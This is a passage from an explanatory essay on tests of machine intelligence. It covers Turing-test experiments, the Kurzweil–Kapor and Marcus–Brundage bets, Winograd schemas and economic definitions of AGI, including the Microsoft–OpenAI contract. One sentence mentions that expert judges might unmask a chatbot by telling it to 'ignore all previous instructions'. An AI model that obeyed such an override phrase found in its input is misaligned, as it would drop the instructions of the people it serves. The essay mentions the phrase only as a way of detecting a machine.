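Temtsin and colleagues obtained the opposite result with GPT-4-Turbo. They followed Turing's paper more closely, with no time limit, and also ran his original party game, in which a man pretends to be a woman. They interpret Turing as saying that a machine passes if judges identify it no more often than they identify the man. In 37 games of each type, judges identified the man in 43% of games and the computer in all but one (97%). Games with the computer averaged about 14 minutes, and only four of the 74 games ended within five minutes. They concluded that a five-minute limit stops judges from examining the players properly.

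The time limit probably does not explain the difference between the two studies. Temtsin and colleagues found that a game's length had no significant effect on whether the judge was right. Jones and Bergen also ran a second experiment of 396 games, each lasting 15 minutes. GPT-5 with the persona won 59% of its games, LLaMa-3.1 won 56% and ELIZA won 17%. The models and prompts are a more likely explanation. GPT-4-Turbo is an older model, and its prompt told it to answer in formal language, in no more than two sentences, and to make frequent grammatical errors. Jones and Bergen's judges likewise recognized GPT-4o in 79% of games when it had no persona. The stricter test therefore shows that one older model failed with one prompt, which is little evidence about newer models.

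A fifteen-minute test with a judge who has no special training may still be too easy. Temtsin and colleagues excluded students of computer science and philosophy from the games with the computer, because Turing said in 1952 that the jury should not be expert about machines. Others want a test of an hour or more with judges who know how language models fail. Jones and Bergen agree that longer games, expert judges, rewards and practice might all change the outcome. They found that people who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were no better at spotting them, but this does not show how specialists would do. Experts might well succeed with tricks like telling the machine to ignore all previous instructions, which would show that it could be told apart from a person but not that it was less intelligent.

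### Tests of newer models

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026), researchers in Finland, tried to reduce the experimenter's influence on the machine's performance. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the experiment that their human participants received and had it write its own role prompt. They expected it to fail because models are trained on much less Finnish than English, and everyday Finnish differs greatly from the written language. In 36 games in May 2026, 17 judges identified the human correctly, 16 chose the machine and 3 were undecided. Judges who relied on language did worse than chance because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. Those who probed the known limits of language models did somewhat better.

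This partly answers the objection that the models pass only because researchers tell them how. But the sample is so small that the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from about one third to two thirds. Although the games lasted from 30 to 100 minutes, judges asked only about five questions each, partly because every judge was also answering someone else's questions.

Speech was harder for machines. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people classified spoken dialogues correctly 73% of the time overall and recognized 84% of the dialogues between a human and a machine. Nine AI models averaged 45% on the same task. In October 2026 the company Tavus said that its system Griffin-Lite was the first to pass a "video Turing test". According to 上观新闻's *AI首次通过“视频图灵测试”，半数人被骗* (2026), 26 of 54 people (48%) took it for a real person in one-minute video calls, compared with 2.4% for the previous system.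 A one-minute call, however, leaves little time for difficult questions.

The largest recent study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026), ran 72,191 tests with 37 AI systems and 1,916 human judges. Its six tasks included conversation, describing pictures, associating words and predicting where people look in an image. The last task shows how far imitation can be from intelligence, because a system that looked in better places than people do would fail it.

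Wellyanto and colleagues made the imitation harder by having a machine pretend to be one particular person. They gave a language model ten years of one author's messages and tested it on 20 of the author's friends and colleagues. In 7 of 10 rounds, the judges chose the machine over a friend who was also imitating the author, and in 13 of 20 they chose the real author over the machine. Neither result differs reliably from chance. Even a clear win for the machine would mainly show that it had learned the author's habits and history, which a very intelligent stranger would not know.

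### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor made a $20,000 bet on a more demanding version of the Turing test. In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), Kapor predicted that no computer would pass by 2029, and Kurzweil predicted that one would. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) explains the rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three people, spending two hours with each. To pass, the computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. It also has to do at least as well as two of the three people when the judges rank the players by how human they seem.

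Eugene Goostman did not meet these conditions. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil found the program lacking, did not claim victory and expected a long period of dubious claims. Jones and Bergen's experiments did not meet the conditions either, because their longest conversations lasted 15 minutes. The bet is still open. In October 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus answering Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the chance of a pass at 85%. If Kurzweil wins, it will be much harder to blame the result on short conversations, but the computer will still have passed by pretending to be human.

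### Bodies, creativity and expertise

Turing thought typed conversation had the advantage of leaving out the body. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad disagreed, and in 1989 he proposed the Total Turing test, in which a robot must also match people in perceiving and acting on the physical world. Paul Schweizer's Truly Total Turing test of 1998 adds that machines must develop such abilities by themselves. In 2025, Temtsin and colleagues knew of no system that could pass either test.

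Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a simpler physical test, the coffee test. A robot enters an ordinary American home it has never seen and makes a cup of coffee, so it has to find the machine, the coffee and a mug and work out how to use them. In January 2024 the company Figure showed a humanoid robot operating a coffee machine after training on that task, but the robot didn't have to work in an unfamiliar kitchen, which is the difficult part. The test covers unfamiliar problems well, but it measures dexterity as well as intelligence, so a person who cannot use their hands might fail it.

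Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed the Lovelace test in 2001 to address the complaint that a machine can pass the Turing test by trickery, without originating anything. A machine passes the Lovelace test if it produces something, such as a story, by a process it can repeat, and its designers cannot explain how it did so from what they know of its design. This seemed very demanding at the time, because programmers wrote most of a program's rules. Developers of language models write almost none of the rules that produce a given sentence, and often cannot trace how the model arrived at it. A model might therefore pass because it is hard to understand, even if its story is dull.

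In 2014 Mark Riedl replaced this condition with a task in which a judge asks for a story, picture or other work that meets requirements the judge has chosen. For example, the judge might ask for a love story with an alien abduction and a helpful talking cat. Modern chatbots handle requests like this easily. Their success is evidence of versatility, but a judge who checks only whether a story meets the requirements will not learn whether it is good.

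Edward Feigenbaum, who helped develop programs that imitate human specialists, wanted to remove small talk from the Turing test. In his 2003 version, a leading scientist, engineer or doctor questions a machine and a fellow expert about their field. The machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell the two apart in one of three chosen fields. The questions are much harder, but the test is much less general, since a machine that knew only medicine could pass. A machine could also fail because it answered better or faster than any expert.

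### Winograd schemas

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, wanted a test that did not require a machine to deceive anyone and did not depend on a judge's opinion. In 2011 he proposed using sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, of a kind that Terry Winograd had described in the 1970s. For example:

*The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big. What is too big?*

The answer is the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes to the suitcase. Grammar doesn't help, because both versions have the same structure. Knowing that "trophy" or "suitcase" appears more often near a certain word shouldn't help either, because the test is meant to exclude sentences that can be solved that way. People answer almost without thinking, because they know that large things don't fit into small ones. Guessing scores 50%, so a machine that scored far higher would seem to need some common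 sense.

At a competition in 2016, the best program answered 58% of the questions correctly. Researchers then tried language models. One method was to replace "it" with each possible noun and see which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy is too big" should be more probable than the version in which the suitcase is too big. This method did better than earlier programs but still made many mistakes. The largest gains came from training models further on tens of thousands of similar questions written by crowd workers. By 2019 a model had reached about 90% on the standard set of 273 questions, close to the human score.

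Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern had helped Levesque develop the challenge. In 2022 they and several colleagues accepted that machines had beaten it but denied, with good reason, that machines had acquired common sense. The model that scored 90% had learned to fill in missing words and could not hold a conversation or plan how to pack a suitcase. It had also been trained on thousands of similar questions, which made those in the challenge much less unfamiliar.

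### Learning and working

A short test shows little about whether a machine can keep learning. In 2012 Goertzel proposed the robot university student test, in which a machine enrolls at a university, takes the same classes as human students and earns a degree. Language models can already do part of this. In a study published in 2024, Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading secretly submitted exam answers written by GPT-4 in five undergraduate psychology modules. Markers failed to detect 94% of them, and on average gave them higher grades than real students' answers. But language models are trained on a great deal of undergraduate psychology before the course begins, so a good grade does not show that they learned anything from the course. Tests such as ARC-AGI try to avoid this problem by using new puzzles.

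The computer scientist Andrew Ng proposed the Turing-AGI test, which he describes in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). A judge designs several days of learning and work for a test-taker, either a machine or a skilled professional, who has a computer with internet access and ordinary software. For instance, the test-taker might train as a call center operator and then take calls, with regular feedback. The machine passes if it does the job as well as a skilled human, and it does not have to hide that it is a machine.

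Ng gives two reasons for his test. The first is that deceiving a judge has little to do with useful work, which he regards as a main goal of AI development. Nilsson's employment test is based on the same idea. The second is that developers adjust their models, at least indirectly, to any fixed set of published questions. Ng's judge is free to choose the work and does not reveal it in advance, so the test keeps the open-ended questioning that Turing valued. But each trial covers only one job, and a company that already sold call center software might easily pass a trial of call center work. To measure generality, judges would have to try many unrelated jobs, at several days each, and Ng does not specify how many would be enough.

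### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Another way to test a wider range of abilities is to use a varied list of tasks. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, offered Elon Musk a bet on such a list in 2022. According to Marcus and Wadhwa (2022), supporters raised the stakes to $500,000, but Musk did not reply. In December 2024 Marcus agreed on a new list of ten tasks with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they agreed that doing eight of the tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000.

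Four of the tasks are ones that an ordinary adult might manage:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and summarize it without inventing anything
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
- write short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts
- learn the basics of a new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it

Two require professional skill, namely writing persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description. The rest would challenge the most capable people:

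- write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays worthy of an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
- turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Using a different program for each task would not count, although the bet allows some adaptation at a reasonable cost. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet would not depend on advances in robotics.

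In January 2025, forecasters in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. *2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the bet's tasks by the end of 2025. The bet is still open, and its judges have broad discretion over what counts as success.

Machines have improved quickly at mathematics since those forecasts. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) reports that an internal version of OpenAI's Astra solved ten problems, each for less than $2,000, where there had been no progress on the main result for at least a decade. OpenAI published the proofs with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. This is strong evidence that machines are close to completing the proof task, though the bet requires success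 on all of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The results also make the task of scientific discovery look much more attainable than it did in 2024. It is harder to judge whether a machine has written a prize-worthy book or screenplay, since critics often disagree about which human works deserve the prizes.

As with the Turing test, success on this list would be much better evidence for general intelligence than failure would be against it. To do eight of the ten tasks, a machine must succeed at two or more of the hardest four, which almost no human could do. A machine that did only the six easier tasks would lose the bet, though a person who could do all six would seem remarkably versatile.

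### Why passing has not settled the question

People proposed most of these tests because machines of the time could not do the task and it seemed to require general intelligence. When a machine later succeeds, an observer can conclude either that it has general intelligence or that the task does not require it. Skeptics who always draw the second conclusion can fairly be accused of moving the goalposts if they have no other evidence. They did have other evidence in the case of Winograd schemas, because the model that succeeded could do little else.

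The language models that passed the three-party test are a harder case because, besides chatting, they can write programs, explain scientific ideas and translate. But these abilities are better evidence of their versatility than the pass is. GPT-4.5 lost most of its games without the persona, even though its knowledge and reasoning ability were the same.

Some researchers think it is a mistake to use people as the standard at all. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes an article in *Science* by Umang Bhatt and others, who argue that Turing's focus on human-like intelligence still shapes discussions of AGI, long after researchers largely stopped using his test as a formal benchmark. They propose to stop asking whether a machine can imitate, match or replace a human, which would rule out the imitation game, Ng's test and any definition of AGI that depends on machines taking over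 human jobs.

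## Why measure intelligence by paid work, and what tests of it have been proposed?

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist who had worked on AI since the 1960s, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". His paper, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, appeared in AI Magazine. Most later attempts to define AGI by paid work are variations on his idea, but their differences can greatly change a machine's score.

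### The employment test

To pass Nilsson's employment test, machines must be able to do the jobs that people normally do. Nilsson would measure their progress by the share of those jobs they can do acceptably. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with emerging technologies, quotes his description of the test and his sample of 22 jobs. *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008), a set of slides for a Stanford class, says the sample came from a list of more than 1,500 jobs. It includes computer programmer, paralegal and geographer, but also dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counselor. Some of these jobs involve physical work, so the test requires physical abilities, which Turing deliberately left out of his.

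Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult. He replied, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" and added that humans do all of those things. No single human does all of them, however, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) doubts that anyone could pass vocational exams for a long list of important jobs. The test therefore compares a machine with an entire workforce. A machine that could do 50 unrelated jobs on the list would score about 3%, although it would be more versatile than any person alive.

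Nilsson required only that machines be able to do the jobs, whether or not employers use them, partly because many jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. MIRI suggested testing this ability with a vocational exam for each job, such as the written and driving exams for a commercial truck license. It leaned toward Nilsson's test as its working definition of AGI.

*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes Nilsson's view that human-level AI would "necessarily imply" that machines could do most of the tasks people perform for pay. If he is right, a machine that cannot do most paid work has not reached the human level. This claim is narrower than the name of his test suggests, because it does not imply that machines which can do the work are intelligent. The Turing test is usually read the other way around, with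 passing treated as strong evidence of intelligence and failing as weak evidence against it. Treating success at paid work as evidence of general intelligence requires a further argument, which depends largely on how the machines come to do the work.

### One educable system or many special-purpose ones

Suppose engineers wrote 1,500 programs, one for each job on the list. Machines could do every job and the score would be 100%, but no machine could do more than one job. If a new occupation appeared, the engineers would have to write another program. The versatility would belong to the engineers, much as Block credited his lookup table's jokes to the people who had written them.

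Combining the programs into one system would not help. MIRI imagined a "Kludge AI" built from the best narrow programs. It would be superhuman at a few tasks and terrible at most others, and it might be unable to transfer what it learned from one field to another. Adams and colleagues gave the example of IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Programmers would have had to rebuild much of Watson before it could work in a call center, which Adams and colleagues compared to performing brain surgery on a person who meets a new kind of task.

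In *Eye on the Prize* (1995), Nilsson described how AI researchers had turned from general problem solvers to specialized "performance programs". He predicted a return to general programs, which would use the specialized ones as tools, as people do. In the 2005 paper, he argued for a single educable system. It would start with a limited but extensive set of built-in abilities, including the ability to learn, and people could then teach it any of thousands of jobs.

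Because of this preference, the measure tests generality instead of counting products. When one system learns many jobs, each new job tests how it handles unfamiliar problems, whereas a program written for a single job never faces that test. Nilsson set a stricter challenge in 1996, which he recounts in his history of AI (Nilsson, 2010). He asked for a robot that could run errands in an ordinary office building for a year without going back to the factory. The occupants would give it tasks that its programmers had not foreseen. They could instruct and train it, but nobody could write new programs for it.

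The employment test does not include this condition, because its score is the fraction of jobs that machines can do, however many machines it takes. To measure generality, a tester would have to require the same system to do all the jobs and record how much teaching each one took. With language models it can be hard to say what counts as the same system, since a company may sell one model as both a coding assistant and a legal assistant, with a different harness for each. Nilsson's distinction between teaching and programming offers a reasonable rule. Giving the model written instructions and tools that it works out how to use is like giving a new employee training and equipment. Writing custom software that does the hard part of the job is more like building another machine.

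### Later definitions

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than Nilsson's test because machines must do better than people, not just do acceptable work, but more lenient because it covers only "most" of the work. OpenAI did not specify whether "most" refers to tasks, jobs, hours or pay, or whether "systems" could mean a large collection of narrow programs. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* also gives a definition with no economic element, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A machine that reasoned brilliantly but could not carry out a project lasting several weeks, for example, could meet that definition but not the Charter's.

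Small changes of wording can matter a great deal. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They defined high-level machine intelligence, which many readers take to mean human-level machine intelligence, as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labor as the point when machines can do the same for every occupation. In both questions they asked respondents to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

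The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines mastering every task by 2047, and every occupation by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation by about the same time, if not before. The 69-year gap is therefore very hard to explain by any real difference between the two events. Respondents may have pictured a task as something short and self-contained, and an occupation as something like a surgeon's whole job. The occupation question also followed questions about particular jobs, which may have made respondents think about the difficulties in more detail. The dates are weak evidence about AI in 2026, but the gap shows that even experts' intuitions about automation depend heavily on whether they are thinking of tasks or occupations.

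Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed in MIT Technology Review in July 2023 testing whether an AI could make $1 million from $100,000 on a retail website within a few months. The AI would have to find a product, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the advertising. A person would help only with steps such as approving a decision or opening a bank account. This would test planning over a long period, which few examinations do. However, most people would fail, so failure would be weak evidence that a machine was below the human level. One success might also be luck. If a thousand copies of an AI each sold a different fashionable gadget, a few would probably make a large profit, so a fair test would need many attempts and a record of all the losses.

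Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, proposed judging AI by the growth of the whole economy. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025, he dismissed companies' announcements that they had reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10% a year. At its recent growth rate of about 3% a year, world output doubles in roughly 23 years, while at 10% it would double in about seven. Growth that fast would be hard to fake, but it would depend on investment, regulation and the supply of electricity as well as on what AI could do.

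Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, described an "economic Turing test" on *Lenny's Podcast* in July 2025. An employer takes on a worker for a trial of one to three months, then decides whether to hire them. If the employer decides to hire the worker and it turns out to be a machine, the machine has passed for that role. Mann would repeat the test across a basket of jobs, much as statisticians use a basket of goods to measure inflation. If machines passed for half of the jobs, weighted by pay, he would say that "transformative AI" had arrived, a term he prefers to AGI. As in Turing's test, the judge does not know which candidates are machines, but here the judge can assess months of finished work, so a pleasant manner would not hide poor performance.

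### The Microsoft–OpenAI contract

For Microsoft and OpenAI, the definition of AGI had financial consequences. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the new technology. OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened, using the Charter's definition. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), the developer Simon Willison traces later changes to the wording and remarks that such an agreement needs a more concrete definition.

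In December 2024 the news site The Information reported on an unpublished 2023 contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. Under the contract, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, this condition was added to wording much like the Charter's. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

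The $100 billion was a cap on investors' returns and had no basis in any theory of intelligence. It made some sense as a contract term, because it kept OpenAI from declaring AGI and cutting Microsoft off before Microsoft had made its money, but it was a poor measure of ability. The same system could earn $100 billion as a monopoly and far less if a rival sold something similar at half the price. Because the contract required only the "ability" to generate the profits, a system could count as AGI before it had earned them. But then someone would have to forecast the profits, and the two companies would have had opposite interests in the forecast.

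In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Once the panel did so, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. But Microsoft's rights to models and products would now last through 2032 even if OpenAI achieved AGI, so less depended on the panel's decision. The announcement did not include the panel's criteria, and in February 2026 the companies said the contract's definition of AGI had not changed.

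Two months later they removed the trigger. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) announced in April, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's license still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI, and Willison concluded that the clause no longer applied. When OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI may have arrived, its payments to Microsoft no longer depended on whether that was true. The companies had strong reasons to find a workable economic definition, and had tried a board's judgment, a sum of money and a panel of experts before settling on fixed dates.

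### Five choices in designing a test

The proposals differ on five points, and most leave at least one of them open.

| Proposal | Unit | Able or actually used | Which year's economy | Quality and cost | One system or many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment test | Jobs | Able | Jobs listed around 2005 | Acceptable work, no cost limit | Either, though Nilsson preferred one |
| OpenAI's Charter | Unspecified | Able | Unspecified | Better than humans, no cost limit | Unspecified |
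| Survey, machine intelligence | Every task | Able | Unspecified | Better and cheaper | Either |
| Survey, full automation | Every occupation | Able | Unspecified | Better and cheaper | Either |
| Suleyman's test | One business | Must make the money | Current market | Tenfold return | One |
| Reported 2023 contract | Profit | Able | Current market | About $100 billion | All of OpenAI's systems |
| Nadella's benchmark | World output | Used | Current economy | 10% growth | All AI together |
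| Mann's test | Jobs weighted by pay | Hired after a trial | Unspecified | Good enough to hire | Unspecified |

A measure's result can depend entirely on whether it counts tasks or jobs. If AI could do 90% of the tasks in every job but never the remaining 10%, it would score 90% on a count of tasks and zero on a count of jobs. Counting jobs gives more weight to the judgment needed to combine tasks, such as noticing that an instruction makes no sense or deciding what to do first. But it can also miss a great deal of ability because of one small obstacle, such as a form that only a licensed person may sign.

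Actual use is easier to observe than ability, but people may keep their jobs even after machines can do them better. The Foresight Institute appeals to the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which implies that a more productive party can still gain by trading with a less productive one. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary may still employ one, because an hour of the lawyer's time is worth more in court. As long as computing power is scarce, companies could reserve it for the work where machines have the greatest advantage and pay people to do the rest. High employment would then not show that machines couldn't do the work.

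Which year's economy to use is less obvious. About 40% of American workers were in agriculture in 1900 and about 2% in 2000, so tractors and combine harvesters would look like a large step toward AGI if measured against the jobs of 1900. But a list of only the jobs people currently hold would understate machines' progress. Nilsson borrows an image from the economist Robin Hanson, in which tasks are a landscape and machines are a rising sea. As the water rises, people move to higher ground, into work such as gourmet cooking or elite hairdressing. If testers counted only the jobs on dry land, the score would stay low however far the sea had risen. The best solution is probably to fix the list on a stated date and test separately whether the same machines can learn occupations that appear later.

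Cost matters more to an employer than to someone measuring intelligence. A machine that did every job better than a person, but at ten times the wage, would meet Nilsson's criterion and fail both survey definitions. If the price of electricity fell by 95%, the machine might meet those definitions too, without becoming more capable. Cost is still somewhat relevant to intelligence. Goertzel, as quoted by MIRI, defines general intelligence partly by what a system can achieve with limited computing resources, and a machine that needs a million attempts to find one good answer seems less intelligent than one that needs three.

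### Weighting by workers and by wages

A test that covers several jobs also needs a way to combine the results. In a town with 1,000 workers in four occupations, for example, a machine might be able to do the work of the programmers and paralegals but not of the other two groups.

| Job | Workers | Pay per worker | Total pay | Can the machine do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home health aide | 400 | $30,000 | $12 million | No |
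| Retail salesperson | 300 | $30,000 | $9 million | No |
| Computer programmer | 200 | $125,000 | $25 million | Yes |
| Paralegal | 100 | $65,000 | $6.5 million | Yes |

The machine can do two of the four jobs, or 50%. Those jobs employ 300 of the 1,000 workers, so its score weighted by workers is 30%. They account for $31.5 million of the $52.5 million that employers pay, so its score weighted by wages is 60%. By Mann's standard of half the jobs weighted by pay, the machine counts as transformative AI in this town, although 70% of the workers do jobs it cannot do. A robot that could do only the other two jobs would score 70% by workers and 40% by wages.

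The machine can also change wages. Suppose that competition from it cuts programmers' pay to $50,000 while everything else stays the same. Programming is now worth $10 million, total pay falls to $37.5 million, and the machine's share drops from 60% to 44%. Its success at programming has therefore put it below Mann's threshold. Statisticians could avoid this by using wages from a fixed year before the machine arrived.

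Weighting jobs by wages makes sense for estimating a machine's economic effect, and weighting them by number of workers makes sense for estimating how many people it might affect, but neither is designed to measure generality. Programming and legal research both consist largely of reading and writing text on a computer, so a machine that can do both may be less versatile than one that can do legal research and care for the elderly. A measure of general intelligence would give more weight to jobs that demand different abilities, and choosing those weights would require a theory of what the abilities are.

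### The case for using paid work

One argument for economic tests is that work is varied. Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, says that what everyone likes about the Turing test is its use as a proxy for a very wide range of abilities. He quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's claim that nothing could win the imitation game without being able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things. The three-party experiments make it hard to believe that a few minutes of small talk require such breadth, but a thousand occupations more plausibly do. A clever shortcut may be enough for one occupation. According to MIRI, Google made its driverless car work partly by mapping almost every road and parking lot in advance. That method would not help anyone run a hotel or counsel a married couple. If one system could do most jobs, general ability would be a much more likely explanation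 than a separate trick for each. This assumes that it really is one system and that its developers did not prepare it separately for each job.

Employers also have a reason to judge strictly, since a company that accepts a faulty bridge design may lose a lawsuit, whereas a student who mistakes a chatbot for a classmate loses nothing. Repeat purchases are the best evidence, because by then customers have had time to find mistakes they missed at first. But customers have to be able to recognize poor work, which is difficult with legal advice or a medical opinion, and they have to be paying for quality. Someone may buy a machine's mediocre translations because they cost almost nothing, without thinking they are as good as a human translator's.

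Paid work also has the advantage that nobody invented it to test machines. The tasks exist because someone needs them done, and they come with missing files, vague instructions and clients who change their minds. Benchmark designers usually remove these difficulties to make marking easier. Next month's work also cannot leak into a model's training data, since it does not exist yet. Even Goodhart's law seems less of a threat, because a developer who aimed only at doing all paid work well, and succeeded, would have built a machine with the ability being measured. This holds only if the measure covers all paid work. Once researchers publish a sample of two hundred tasks, developers can prepare for it as they would for any other benchmark.

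Economic tests also let people start measuring without first agreeing on what intelligence is. Adams and colleagues, twelve researchers with very different approaches to AGI, thought human intelligence too varied for a comprehensive, fine-grained measure to be practical. They adopted Nilsson's goal as the best they could agree on. People who disagree about whether a machine understands French can still agree that a client accepted its translation. But anyone who wants to draw a conclusion about intelligence still has to explain why success at known jobs predicts success at unfamiliar ones. Intelligence test scores predict people's performance at work to some extent, but the same may not be true of machines.

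Finally, paid work matters to society whether or not it reveals anything about intelligence. Hayes and Ford had argued that human cognition is not in short supply, so there is no need to automate all of it. Nilsson replied that the chance to replace people with cheaper machines would be an irresistible motive to try. He expected total output to rise, but warned that people who lost their jobs might not find others and that society would have to find ways to share the wealth. A government planning for that needs to know which jobs machines can do, at what cost and how soon employers will use them, and it would learn little of this from a score on a reasoning test. This is a strong reason to measure economic usefulness, but not a reason to treat it as evidence of intelligence.

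## Where do economic usefulness and intelligence come apart?

Most objections to economic measures of intelligence start from a machine or a person whose earnings do not match their abilities.

### Useful machines that do one thing

A machine can be very useful without being generally intelligent. Farm machines feed most of the world, and calculators replaced rooms full of clerks. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, can find in minutes a shape that might take a laboratory months to work out, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. None of these machines can do anything outside its specialty. Profits don't show general intelligence either. In *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, Marcus points out that iPhones aren't AGI, though they have earned Apple hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than the $100 billion threshold for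 AGI in OpenAI's reported contract with Microsoft.

A defender of economic tests can exclude such machines by requiring one system to do many different jobs, as Nilsson preferred. But developers could still train that system for each job separately. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as navigating a web browser or making financial models in Excel. Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compared this with the era of expert systems. Specialists then helped to program their own reasoning into computers, whereas they now supply worked examples.

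Patel recalls a dinner at which a biologist described looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that developers could easily train a model for it. But Patel notes that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that the biologist will soon have some other small task to do. Patel concludes that people are worth employing because nobody has to set up a new training program for every such task.

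Doing many jobs is therefore good evidence of generality only if the system learned many of them without special preparation. With this condition, it matters much less whether anyone pays for the work. A machine that quickly mastered an unfamiliar board game would provide the same kind of evidence, even though nobody would pay for that skill.

### Intelligence that earns nothing

Intelligent people may earn nothing, such as a parent who runs a household or a ten-year-old who speaks three languages. Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of an economy's output, leaves out most household work, and *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) assigns no value to AI's help with that work.

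Machines can also have abilities that nobody can buy. A machine might take a year to finish a day's work, cost $10,000 an hour to run, or stay in the laboratory because its developer fears misuse. A defender can reply that a test should measure what a machine can do, as Nilsson's does, and not what it earns. This reply answers the cases of the parent and the expensive and restricted machines. It is weaker for the slow machine, which could not direct air traffic however good its judgment was. It also requires someone to test the machine, since sales figures are not enough.

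A test based on jobs gives little credit for abilities that few employers need. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recounts that AI made mistakes with four-digit sums in 2023, but in 2026 it took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carried a $1 million prize. Very few people prove theorems for a living, so the achievement would hardly change the share of jobs that machines can do.

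In *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, the AI researcher Julian Togelius (2024) imagines taking a language model, a computer and a big battery into the distant past. The model could give advice, but it could not sow a field, milk a cow or build a boat, and a farming economy can support only a few advisers. It would be less useful there, though no less intelligent than it is today. Nilsson might have replied that an accountant on the same trip would soon learn to milk a cow. But the accountant has hands, and lacking them does not make the model less intelligent.

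### Water, diamonds and arithmetic

Prices depend on scarcity as well as usefulness. Adam Smith remarked in 1776 that diamonds cost a great deal and water almost nothing, even though water is extremely useful and diamonds have little use. Economists in the 1870s explained this by marginal value, the value of one more unit. A person's first gallon of water each day keeps them alive, and they would pay almost anything for it. They use the next few for cooking and washing. The hundredth might go on the lawn and be worth perhaps a cent to them. Since all the gallons are alike, a seller who wants to sell a hundred has to charge about a cent for each. Diamonds are so scarce that even the last one on sale goes to someone who will pay thousands of dollars.

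Multiplying long numbers by hand takes as much concentration as it did in 1900, when businesses hired clerks to do it, but calculators have made the answers almost free. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that pay will depend less on how much skill a task takes than on how hard it is to automate, which depends on how easily people can measure the result. Once machines can do a task, competition pushes its price toward the cost of the computing. A new way of measuring results could therefore eliminate the high pay for some kinds of work, even though the workers would be as skilled as before.

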